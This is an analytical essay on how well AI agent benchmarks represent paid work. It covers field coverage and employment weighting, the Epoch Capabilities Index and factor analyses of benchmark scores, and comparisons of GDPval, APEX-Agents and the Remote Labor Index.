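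Treating the drop from 65% to 34% as a correction requires the strong assumption that the non-programming tasks represent everything else people do, including teaching, nursing and selling houses. If those tasks are mostly online shopping and travel bookings, the 30% is almost no evidence about the work they are meant to represent.

It is more honest to treat the score on untested work as unknown. Suppose the other tasks reasonably represent fields with 40% of employment, and nothing in the suite represents the remaining 52.4%. The tested work contributes 0.076 × 80 + 0.40 × 30, or about 18 points. The untested work could add between 0 and 52 points, so the weighted score is between 18% and 70%. That range is too wide for a useful forecast, but it accurately reflects how little the suite covers.

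Reweighting also makes a score noisier, because a minority of the tasks now carry most of the weight. If the suite has 200 tasks, the 60 outside programming determine 92% of the weighted score, and the standard error rises from about 3.0 points to 5.5.

The choice of weights can decide which model ranks first. A second model that scores 70% on programming and 40% elsewhere has an ordinary average of 61%, below the first model's 65%, but its weighted average is 42%, above the first model's 34%. Anyone comparing models should therefore ask for the score in each field and the number of tasks behind it. The weighted average is then useful mainly for checking how much the headline score depends on programming.

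### How well the mismatch holds up

Programming can be a means of doing other work, as the first section noted. An agent that writes a script to reconcile invoices is doing accounting. The labels are sometimes arbitrary for the same reason. One task asks for a music recommendation system, which could count as media work because of its subject or as programming because of how someone would build it. But a model can write excellent code and still not know which invoices a company is allowed to pay late, so programming tests can't replace tests of accounting. (Whether programming scores at least predict scores in other fields is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

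The skill weights are also less precise than they appear. O\*NET ratings measure how important an activity is to an occupation, not how many hours it takes. A surgeon may spend little time calming frightened patients and still rate it as very important. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their figures only approximate each skill's relative importance across the labour market.

A more serious problem is that a benchmark can touch a category while testing very little of the work in it. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) links its test items to O\*NET occupations and reports how many of each occupation's work activities they cover. For economists, the top AI systems score 0.88 on 114 items, but those items cover only 2 of the occupation's 10 relevant activities. The number of items makes the result look more thorough than it is.

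Measured coverage also depends on how strictly researchers assign tasks. In *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, Hudson (2026) sorted 452 public benchmarks into O\*NET's 41 general work activities for Commonwealth Bank of Australia. He assigned whole benchmarks by what they mainly measure, and found none for the physical and managerial activities. Wang and colleagues let each task count towards several skills and found 35 of 41 covered. Even Hudson was lenient in places, counting MMLU's exam questions towards "judging the qualities of objects, services, or people".

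Employment weights also describe the present economy, and wages give no weight to work that nobody does yet because it costs too much, such as checking every line of every supplier contract. Shifts in the job market are a minor concern here, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that computer and mathematical jobs will grow only from 3.2% of employment in 2024 to 3.4% in 2034. (The 2024 figure differs from the earlier 3.4% because it comes from a separate series with a larger total.)

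Benchmark builders may also have left out physical and interpersonal work deliberately. Wang and colleagues included two benchmarks of physical work, but they found robotics tests hard to map and advise caution about those results. A benchmark of office software need not test plumbing, which is a scope boundary in the previous section's terms. Scope is a weaker justification for neglecting management if 88% of management work is digital.

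That 88% may be too high, however, because Claude had to choose between "digital" and "physical" from a short description, and a difficult conversation with an employee is neither. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) warns that a task that sounds suitable for AI may in practice depend on being present, responding in real time or taking responsibility for the outcome. Much of a manager's work has at least one of these features.

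The results for law also need qualifying because the study covers only agent benchmarks. Wang and colleagues say that many fields with few agent tasks already have plenty of simpler, single-step tests. The 0.3% figure therefore means that researchers have rarely tested whether an agent can carry out a piece of legal work from start to finish, not that they have ignored law.

The main finding holds despite these doubts. Programming makes up a far larger share of agent tests than of jobs or pay, and management makes up a far smaller share. The size of the gap for a smaller field such as engineering is much less certain.

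### How complex a task agents can complete

Even in a well-covered field, the tasks may be too simple to say much about the work. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried to measure how complex a task agents can complete without help. A program takes the record of an agent's clicks and commands and groups them into meaningful steps, such as "adjust title fonts". The number of the smallest such steps is the task's complexity, *k*. The agent's autonomy is then the highest complexity at which its success rate still reaches a chosen threshold *H*:

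autonomy = max {*k* : success rate at *k* ≥ *H*}

Outside computing, business and office work, few tasks had a complexity above 6. In software engineering, where agents had the most tasks, success fell sharply as complexity rose. Agents did best on self-contained thinking and production. They did worse, even on simple tasks, when they had to find information or coordinate with others.

The paper suggests using these curves to decide how much to delegate. If an agent scores below 80% on tasks as complex as "implement a reinforcement learning algorithm", the user should split the job into smaller pieces and delegate those.

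The measure has some weaknesses. Because the steps come from what an agent did, an agent that takes unnecessary steps makes an easy task look complex. In the paper's examples, looking for instructions in a README file is at level 8, while writing functions to load and prepare datasets is at level 4. When the team asked a model to compare tasks at neighbouring levels, it judged the higher-level task more complex in 82.6% of cases. The formula can also mislead if success doesn't fall steadily as the level rises. An agent that succeeds on 90%, 85%, 70% and 82% of tasks at levels 1 to 4 has an autonomy of 4 at a threshold of 80%, although it fails three in ten tasks at level 3.

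Wang and colleagues draw three principles for benchmark design from their results. Benchmarks should cover neglected digital fields such as management and law, or spread widely across fields. Their tasks should be as varied and complex as real work, which favours tasks written by people over tasks generated by software. Graders should mark intermediate steps as well as the final result, so that it is clear where a failing agent went wrong.

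### Widening coverage cheaply

The first two principles conflict because realistic tasks need experts, who are expensive. One way to avoid this cost is to build questions from documents that professions already publish. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) did this for 116 occupations across all 21 of the major groups it used, much broader coverage than any benchmark in the tables above has.

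For each occupation, their system searches only a list of trusted sources, such as regulators and licensing bodies. It extracts a short passage and turns it into a six-option question whose answer must follow from the passage. One question for veterinarians is about limiting exposure to anaesthetic gas during surgery on large animals. The answer comes from US workplace safety guidance, which recommends a concentration of no more than 2 parts per million over a period of up to an hour.

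Automatic filters then discard faulty questions, along with any that three cheaper models can all answer. The final set has 480 questions. The best of the 15 models, Claude Opus 4.6, answered 62.4% correctly without web access. The leading models did much better in healthcare (78% to 80%) than in office and administrative support (36% to 43%).

Krishnan and colleagues also reweighted the scores by each occupation's total wages. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose to 66.8% and GPT-5.4's rose from 60.3% to 64.2%, and the leading models kept their order. This is reassuring about *ORQA*, but it was an easy test because the team had already allocated questions to the major groups according to their wages. Reweighting could easily change the results more for a suite that is 70% programming.

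Covering 116 occupations with 480 questions leaves about four for each, so GPT-5.4's score of 0% for actuaries is weak evidence of how well it can do their work. The filter also removes easy questions, which lowers the scores, especially for the three cheaper models, which were among the 15 tested. When people checked a sample of questions, they agreed with the automatic quality decisions only about 67% of the time.

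*ORQA* also tests what is written down about a job, which is only part of doing it. Many of the hard questions require an exact number or clause, such as an airline's rule on boarding pay for delayed flights, which a flight attendant would look up. Web search raised the leading models' scores to between 78% and 80%. *ORQA* acknowledges this limit, stating that a right answer shows agreement with a professional source, not that a model would make the right decision at work.

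Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, in the Brookings working paper mentioned in the first section, have an AI system write practical exams instead. It starts from an O\*NET task, such as computing a client's taxes. A model then writes the instructions, invents the data, prepares an answer key and programs a script to mark the results. If the script doesn't give the answer key full marks, the system tries again, and after three failures it discards the exam.

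This makes each exam cheap, but few tasks are suitable. Of the 2,058 core tasks the paper examined in business and finance, management, and computing, only 149, or about 7%, met the requirement that a model could do them remotely using only text, with no tools. The share was lowest in computing (3.9%), so the bottleneck differs from the one Wang and colleagues found. Programming is easy to test if the model can run code, but these exams allow only text, which makes it hard to test.

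Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced a valid exam for 83% of the tasks and OpenAI's o3 for only 16%, though the authors had developed the system using Claude. They also checked whether models score higher on exams they wrote themselves. For 13 tasks, all three exam-writing models produced valid exams. On o3's exams for these tasks, o3 scored 43%, Claude 26% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21%, but Claude did slightly worse than o3 on Claude's exams.

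In the paper's most striking result, average scores rose from 40.5% for models released in 2024 to 66.5% for those released in 2025. Much of this rise may have come from models submitting valid answers more often. The 2024 models failed to do so about 35% of the time on average, compared with about 5% for the 2025 models. GPT-4o, for example, often explained how to complete an exam instead of attempting it. Dividing each average score by the share of valid submissions gives about 62% and 70%, which shrinks the gain from 26 points to 8. This calculation is crude, and it leaves out failures to attempt the work, which matter even though they differ from poor accounting skill.

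Some exams test only part of the work their category label suggests. One, on which models averaged 79.9%, covers monitoring and evaluating financial staff and recommending promotions or dismissals. This counts as a management task, but a text-only exam can cover only the paperwork.

### Weighting by what workers want done

Workers' preferences, as well as wages, can help identify which tasks matter. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, May 2026) starts from a survey in which more than 1,500 US workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would like AI to take over each duty of their job. The researchers kept occupations with an average rating above 3, ranked them by total wages and chose 35. They then built 130 tasks around duties that workers wanted to hand over and that a grader could check on a computer.

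For reporters, one such duty is checking facts against reference material. The *JobBench* task supplies several years of water-quality data and official guidance, and the agent has to work out which communities' water exceeded the safety limits. GDPval's task for the same occupation is to edit a story from a pre-assembled packet of sources.

Each task is graded on about 36 yes-or-no criteria linked in chains, and an agent earns the marks for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it. On the harder half of the tasks, the best system tested, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.9%. It scored 64.2% in the arts and media and 38.8% in management. A model's score can also depend on its harness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 36.9% with one and 30.6% with another.

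GPT-5.4 scored 83% on GDPval and only 38.9% on *JobBench*, but this gap doesn't show that agents are worst at the work people most want to give them. The scores are on different scales, since GDPval counts how often graders rate the AI's work as at least equal to a professional's. *JobBench* also has an easier set of tasks for the same 35 occupations, with fewer conflicting sources and no need for web searches. Scores on that set were 26 to 31 points higher, so much of the difficulty comes from how the team built the tasks.

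Choosing tasks by workers' preference suits an employer who wants to know whether AI could relieve staff of tedious work. It is a poor guide to how many jobs AI could replace, because it leaves out the duties workers would rather keep. It also does little to cover the neglected interpersonal skills. Li and colleagues say their tasks are digital and document-heavy, and do not represent real-time collaboration or long-term work within an organisation.

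## Testing whether scores in one field predict ability in another

Agent benchmarks contain little management and almost no legal work, but that would matter less if scores on the existing tests predicted how well models do everything else. Something like this happens with people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single underlying quantity, the general factor, accounts for much of this correlation. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that this factor strongly predicts job performance, although the tests contain few actual job tasks.

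AI models' scores on different benchmarks are also correlated. Epoch AI compared model rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. This correlation is the best argument for narrow benchmarks. If the models that are better at mathematics are also better at bookkeeping, a mathematics test helps an accountant choose between them even though it contains no bookkeeping.

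### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI uses these correlations to combine dozens of benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the method that Ho and colleagues developed for it, each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. An S-shaped curve links them to the expected score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

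A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Scores rise with capability, slowly near 0% and 100%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly they rise in between. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

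Nobody observes *C*, *D* or *α* directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared, because other models have scores on both models' benchmarks.

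The scores alone don't fix the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty, for instance, would leave all the predictions unchanged. The paper therefore gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now fits the same curve with a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model, and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. (The spacing between values depends on modelling assumptions, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out.)

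A single capability estimate for each model reproduces the benchmark scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Ho and colleagues also used the estimate to predict METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The estimate accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA alone and 62% for the median single benchmark. This is good evidence for combining tests, although METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, which the benchmarks behind the estimate already cover well.

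The index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark in two would roughly double its weight without adding any information.

### How many abilities the scores contain

Researchers can use two similar methods to check whether one number is enough to summarize models' test scores. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. Factor analysis is meant to exclude variation that is specific to each test.

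In Krakauer's analysis of 19 models on five tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, the first component explained 90% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 common benchmarks. The share is lower on agent benchmarks, which *Messier* (2026) divides into five groups: programming, research and reasoning, enterprise workflows, graphical interfaces, and function calling. Across 55 models, the first component explained 54.8% of the variance, and it took three to explain 80%.

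Krakauer's analysis and *Messier*'s are easy to compare because both have five columns of scores. If all *k* columns have the same correlation *r* with one another, the first component's share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. Five unrelated tests would give 20%. A share of 90% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88, and 54.8% to about 0.44. So an agent's results in one kind of work seem to predict its results in another much less well than one exam score predicts another. Some of the difference may come from the choice of models, since a sample with both very weak and very strong models will show higher correlations.

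*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the most relevant study for economic claims because it includes benchmarks meant to resemble paid work. Zhu took 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard in July 2026 and classed four as economic: GDPval, Terminal-Bench (work at a computer's command line) and two tests of agents that use tools, one of them set in banking. He had complete scores for 96 model configurations, counting the same model at two reasoning settings as two. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the economic ones correlated almost as strongly with the academic ones as with each other. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under a rule Zhu had fixed in advance.

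That rule counts a dimension only if it is larger than random numbers would produce, which is hard for a second dimension when the first is so large. The sizes of the 12 dimensions have to add up to 12. The first was 9.53, which left 2.47 for the other eleven. The second had to reach 1.57 to count, but it was 0.91. A modest but real "paid work" ability could easily fail this test. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four economic benchmarks did group together, but the group also included a set of hard terminal tasks and a test of broad factual knowledge.

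In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Burnham found a hint of a second dimension in the organisation's benchmark data. The first component captures about half the variance. Models that score high on the second tend to do well at using computers, simulated office work and the factory-building game Factorio, but poorly at vision and advanced mathematics. Burnham first thought the second component separated agentic skill from other skills, but a colleague said "it's Claude", and the five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's. The details are shaky because the component was only borderline significant and Burnham had filled gaps in the data using each model's nearest neighbours.

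The pattern has partly lasted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that recent Claude models still do better on software benchmarks than their general index predicts. In mathematics, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within a point of their general index, while earlier models fell further short. These comparisons use a separate version of the index for each field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales every version to the pace of the general index, so the mathematics and software versions rise at about the same pace. They can show that one developer's models are unusually good at mathematics, but not whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at programming.

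An informal analysis on an online forum grouped 27 benchmarks based only on which models did well on them. It put chess puzzles in the same group as GDPval, SWE-bench Verified and APEX-Agents. Perhaps they all require thinking several steps ahead. But many pairs of benchmarks had few models in common, so the grouping could also be noise.

### A common ability or separate efforts

Burnham offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In what he calls the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, developers must improve each ability separately, for example by buying training data field by field, and they do so because customers want models that can do many things. The scores would look much the same in both worlds. Burnham still considered the question open when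 he returned to it for Epoch AI in August 2026.

Some evidence suggests that a common ability helps AI systems across different fields. They have improved at Epoch AI's puzzles from an undisclosed game, which developers are unlikely to have trained them on. They also do nearly as well on MirrorCode in rarely used programming languages as in popular ones. Burnham suggests that the common ability might be the length of text over which a model can keep reasoning coherently, though this is a guess. But game puzzles and programming tasks are both self-contained problems, so success at them is weak evidence of the ability to, say, manage a project.

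Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham calls this weak evidence for the contingent view. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive either, since training on one industry's tasks might also help with another's.

The answer matters most for fields that nobody tests. If a common ability underlies performance in different fields, models should get better at supplier negotiations even if no developer works on that skill. If progress comes from separate efforts in each field, models will improve at negotiation only when someone works on it, and their mathematics scores won't predict how well they negotiate. We can't tell which is true from the published correlations because they all come from fields that have benchmarks, and developers are most likely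 to work on those fields.

### How a shared trend can mislead

Newer models are better at nearly everything, and this alone can produce a very high correlation. Suppose that a developer releases five models in succession, and each takes two tests:

| Release | Test A | Test B | A minus its trend | B minus its trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 12 | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 33 | 28 | −2.4 | +2.1 |
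| 3 | 52 | 36 | +2.0 | −3.0 |
| 4 | 63 | 55 | −1.6 | +2.9 |
| 5 | 80 | 64 | +0.8 | −1.2 |

The correlation between the two tests is 0.98, but this doesn't prove that they measure the same thing, because the release number alone has a correlation of 0.99 with test B. Scores rise by an average of 14.6 points per release on A and 13.1 on B. The last two columns show how far each model lies above or below these straight-line trends, and their correlation is about −0.95. Every model that did better than expected on A did worse than expected on B.

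Which number matters depends on the decision. The trend can predict whether the next release will do better on B, as long as it continues. Between two models of the same age, though, the one with the higher score on A would be the wrong choice for B. In practice, five models could not establish the negative relationship either, because departures of one to three points from the trend are within the sampling error of a 200-question test.

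Real scores have the same problem, though less severely. Epoch AI warns that its correlations are higher for benchmarks that span many years of models. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Krakauer analysed models within shorter periods, using four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% for those released from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that general ability split into more separate abilities when developers began to build specialised reasoning models. But the last period contains only four models, which can produce at most three components, so the first would explain much of the variance even if the tests had nothing in common. Krakauer treats the result as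 provisional.

Zhu used a larger sample and removed the trend by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time, then analysing what remained. The first factor's share of the variance that the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, so a single factor still dominated. The margin of error on that drop is very wide, from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. The invented example therefore exaggerates the danger. Release dates account for part of the agreement between benchmarks, but models of similar age still differ in ways that show up across many tests.

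### Three better checks

The simplest improvement is to compare models released within a few months of each other, as Zhu advises for buyers. But such models often have similar scores, so noise hides real relationships. If the true abilities of a group of models have a standard deviation of 3 points on each test, and each score has a standard error of 3 points, then half the variance in the scores is noise, and two tests of exactly the same ability would show a correlation of only 0.5. A low correlation among similar models may therefore mean only that the tests are too short.

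A stricter check is to predict scores in one field from scores in the others. Zhu removed each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven, testing on models he had not used to fit the prediction. Release timing and model size accounted for 46% of the variation in the economic scores. A simple average of the other benchmarks accounted for 77%, so test scores contain useful information beyond the date. Using three factors instead of one average raised this to 81%. That gain was reliable with the linear methods that predicted best, but with methods based on decision trees, three factors predicted worse than the average.

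When Zhu hid GDPval, the other three economic benchmarks were still among the predictors, so the impressive 77% doesn't measure how accurately academic tests alone predict paid work. He says that hiding all four at once would be a sharper test, but he did not run it. All four also use automated or comparative grading, so success at predicting them is little evidence about work that is hard to benchmark.

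The most convincing check is to write down a prediction before anyone knows the result. Burnham proposes finding an unusual benchmark that developers can't have trained on and seeing whether scores on it follow the general component. He concedes that outsiders don't know what would be unusual for a model, because they don't know what it was trained on. He also suspects that new benchmarks get more attention when the top models do badly on them, which would bias any collection of published benchmarks.

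An organisation can run a small version of this test on its own work. It might choose eight models released in the same half-year, record their index values, and predict how they will rank on 40 supplier negotiations that it has never published. It should decide in advance what would count as failure. With eight models, a rank correlation stronger than about 0.74, positive or negative, would occur by chance roughly one time in 20, so a result of 0.5 would be inconclusive.

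Zhu's study shows why it matters to decide in advance. He predicted that adjusting for release dates would lower the first factor's share by at least 15 points, and when it fell by 14.9, he reported that the prediction had failed. But his plan did not specify a prediction method, and the conclusion about the three-factor model depends on which method is used.

### Weighting tests by what they predict in the economy

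All of these checks compare tests with other tests. Ideally, researchers would weight each benchmark by how well it predicts an economic outcome, as education researchers have done with school exams. Burnham hopes that an extra point on the index might one day translate into a revenue figure.

*The Anatomy of a High-Return Question* (Moreno-Medina, Nielsen and Rodriguez, 2026) linked exam answers from Texas schools in the late 1990s and early 2000s to the students' earnings at about age 25. The data included roughly 12 million student records and the text of over 3,500 questions. For each question, the paper estimated a "price", the difference in expected earnings between students who answered it correctly and those who didn't, holding their other answers fixed. A student's reweighted score is the sum of the prices of the questions they got right.

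Averaged across questions, students who answered correctly went on to earn about 28% more than those who answered incorrectly. When the researchers controlled for students' answers to the other questions, the difference fell to about 1%. The other questions therefore capture most of what any one question predicts about earnings, as we would expect if there were a strong general factor.

Yet reweighting the questions widened the gaps between white students and Black or Hispanic students by about 45%. It also changed individual rankings. Among students in the same twentieth of the usual score distribution, reweighted scores often spread over more than two standard deviations. So the usual total can be a poor measure of what matters for a particular outcome, even when all the questions correlate.

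The same method would be very hard to apply to AI. Estimating separate weights for 12 benchmarks requires outcomes for many more than 12 models. With outcomes for only five, countless sets of weights would fit perfectly but give different predictions for a sixth model. Companies mostly report revenue for the whole business rather than for each model, and revenue depends on prices, marketing and existing customers as well as ability. Revenue has also risen over the same years as every benchmark, so it would show the same misleading correlation as in the invented example.

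The prices from the Texas study can't be applied to AI either. Moreno-Medina and colleagues found the highest prices for spatial reasoning and for mathematics skills that involve following a procedure through several steps, such as applying a formula. Basic reading comprehension also ranked above half of the mathematics skills. But a teenager who can carry out a long calculation probably has other qualities that employers pay for, and a spreadsheet can do the same calculation without those qualities. For AI, outcomes closer to the work, such as whether a client accepts a project, are more practical because researchers can collect them for each model.

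### What a correlation can support

The evidence supports using a broad index to rank models whose scores are far apart. A model 15 points ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index will probably also be better at office tasks that no benchmark contains. For models a point or two apart, a developer's specialisation could easily reverse the order.

A broad index can also help show whether progress has sped up, since a sudden change across many tests is harder to explain by the quirks of one. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised false alarms in 38% of the simulations with no change in pace. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. Even a real acceleration might be confined to the mathematics and reasoning tasks that make up much of the index.

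Correlation doesn't show how capable a model is at an untested kind of work. If three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on an exam and complete 2%, 3% and 4% of real projects, the correlation is a perfect 1. The index's formula has the same limitation, because it needs the difficulty of the new work, which can't be calculated from the model's other scores. If a model stands at 150 and the slope for the new work is 0.1, the model should succeed about 73% of the time at a difficulty of 140, 12% at 170 and 2% at 190. Knowing that the work is paid isn't enough to determine its difficulty, since the same models have scored far lower on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval, as the next section explains.

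Several models of differing ability have to attempt the work before its difficulty can be estimated. It helps if some of them score well away from 0% and 100%, because Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks that almost every model fails. The index can then be used to make a reasonable estimate of how untested models would score.

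## Choosing tests built from paid work

In February 2026, the best AI system matched or beat professionals on 74% of the tasks in GDPval but on only 4% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. On APEX-Agents, a third test of paid work, the best score was 30%. Depending on which score they saw, someone might expect AI to replace most office workers soon or think it could do hardly any paid work.

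The table is based on the February review by Brand and Burnham.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | OpenAI | Mercor | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| Tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 480 (all public) | 240 (10 public) |
| Kind of work | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | Freelance projects, mostly design and multimedia |
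| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's | A model checks the answer against a rubric | People judge whether a client would accept the work |
| Web access | Yes | No | Yes |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

### Where the tasks come from

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, it covers the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work, and each task went through about five human reviews. One task is to prepare a customer quote as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer. The model gets a price list, has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web, and must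 produce a spreadsheet.

Experts in the occupation being tested grade GDPval results by ranking unlabelled pieces of work, and each comparison takes them over an hour. They could sometimes guess which model had produced an output because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so one grader's verdict is weak evidence. GDPval leaves out physical work and tasks that require talking to other people, using proprietary software, handling personal data or drawing on extensive unwritten knowledge.

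Mercor's tasks for APEX-Agents also come from professionals, but they are set in messier working environments. In one task, the agent has to work out what payments to shareholders would be worth today if a company became a real estate investment trust. The agent's folder contains the documents it needs, along with files about unrelated companies and projects. About 90% of the tasks end in a written answer, and a model checks whether that answer contains the facts listed in a rubric. The test covers only three professions, and the agent can't ask the client questions. Mercor also used AI models to make the tasks harder during review, which may have made them less typical of the work.

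The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) consists of work that freelancers had already done. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. They collected 550 projects this way, added some from other sources, and kept 240. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. In one project, a freelancer used photographs to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of the product's features, and reported spending 60 hours on the work.

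Evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. The team first tried detailed rubrics but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

The index leaves out physical work, projects that require contact with the client, and work whose success takes time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also leaves out work that evaluators can't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Brand and Burnham note that the index leaves out much of remote labour, just as GDPval leaves out much of GDP.

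Mazeika and colleagues also report that evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. But nearly all the work failed, and two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree on 94% of them (0.97² + 0.03²). The figure is therefore weak evidence that evaluators agree on which projects pass, and that kind of agreement matters more as scores rise.

### Why the scores were 74%, 30% and 4%

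Differences between models can't explain much of the gap. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index at a medium setting. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 30% and 4% on the other two tests, the best score on each.

**Task length**, the most obvious explanation, doesn't fit the results well. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, at two hours, yet its best score was well below the best score on GDPval's seven-hour tasks. Within the Remote Labor Index, newer models' success rates don't fall as projects get longer, and may rise slightly. Many of the long projects involve fiddly detail that takes a person many hours but isn't necessarily hard for a machine. Prices also differ less than hours do. The average freelance project cost its client about $600, and two hours with an experienced corporate lawyer can cost more.

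**Output type** probably explains more. GDPval and APEX-Agents mostly require text and office documents, which AI models handle much better than video, animation and 3D design. On the Remote Labor Index, the early successes were concentrated in sound editing, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists amateurish quality as a reason for 45.6% of failures and incomplete work as a reason for 35.7%. Another 14.8% involved inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. (A project could fail for several reasons.)

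**The harness** held scores down on at least two of the tests. In the first Remote Labor Index runs, agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. One harness used a Linux desktop, which can't run Photoshop. Another steered models towards a separate video generator, Veo 3, so an agent's video could fail because Veo was bad at rendering text. The makers later added software and extended the time limit, but Claude Opus 4.5, tested after these changes, still scored just under 4%. In APEX-Agents, the agent has to manage 79 special tools, many of which only repackage ordinary programming libraries. Brand and Burnham suspect that a plain coding harness would do better.

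GDPval's setup was closer to what ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude have, but Patwardhan and colleagues still found easy gains. GPT-5's win rate rose by about 5 percentage points when they told it to check its work carefully and look at its documents as images, and had it choose the best of four attempts. The share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%.

**Grading** also differs, so the three percentages measure different things. GDPval's 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro consists of 60% wins and 14% ties. Graders preferred the professional's work in the other 26% of comparisons, less than half as often as they preferred the model's. If two equally good professionals also tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% of the comparisons and score 57%. The better of two documents may still not be good enough to use, and on the Remote Labor Index the work must also be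 acceptable to a client.

Appearance may have affected the GDPval results too. In the original tests, Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for layout and formatting, and GPT-5 for accuracy and following instructions. Claude came first, with wins or ties on 47.6% of the tasks. Good formatting is valuable in a slide deck, but it doesn't make up for a wrong price in a customer's quote. Brand and Burnham could not tell to what extent the experts had judged the work as a paying customer would.

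A rubric can be lenient or strict depending on how its makers combine the item scores. If a task has ten required items and a model has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it will meet 90% of the items on average but all ten only 35% of the time.

Since the three tests differ in all these ways, no one can say how many points each factor accounts for. The best guess is that the type of output explains most of the difference between 74% and 4%. The 30% for APEX-Agents is harder to explain, because its output is mostly text. Its cluttered folders, deliberately difficult tasks and awkward tools probably all contributed.

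### How the scores have changed since February

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave an automation rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index came out in October 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

The figure to use for Fable 5's score is 15.8%, which is now on both the Center's page and Scale Labs' official leaderboard. Some accounts give 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government had restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete. It corresponds to 35 successes, which would be 14.6% of all 240 projects if Fable 5 had failed the rest. Since 15.8% corresponds to 38 successes,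 evaluators probably graded the remaining 22 projects later and passed three of them, but this is only an inference from the percentages.

Fable 5 still led the leaderboard in late July. The 15.8% figure therefore predates GPT-6 Astra and the later Claude models, and the best current system may well do better.

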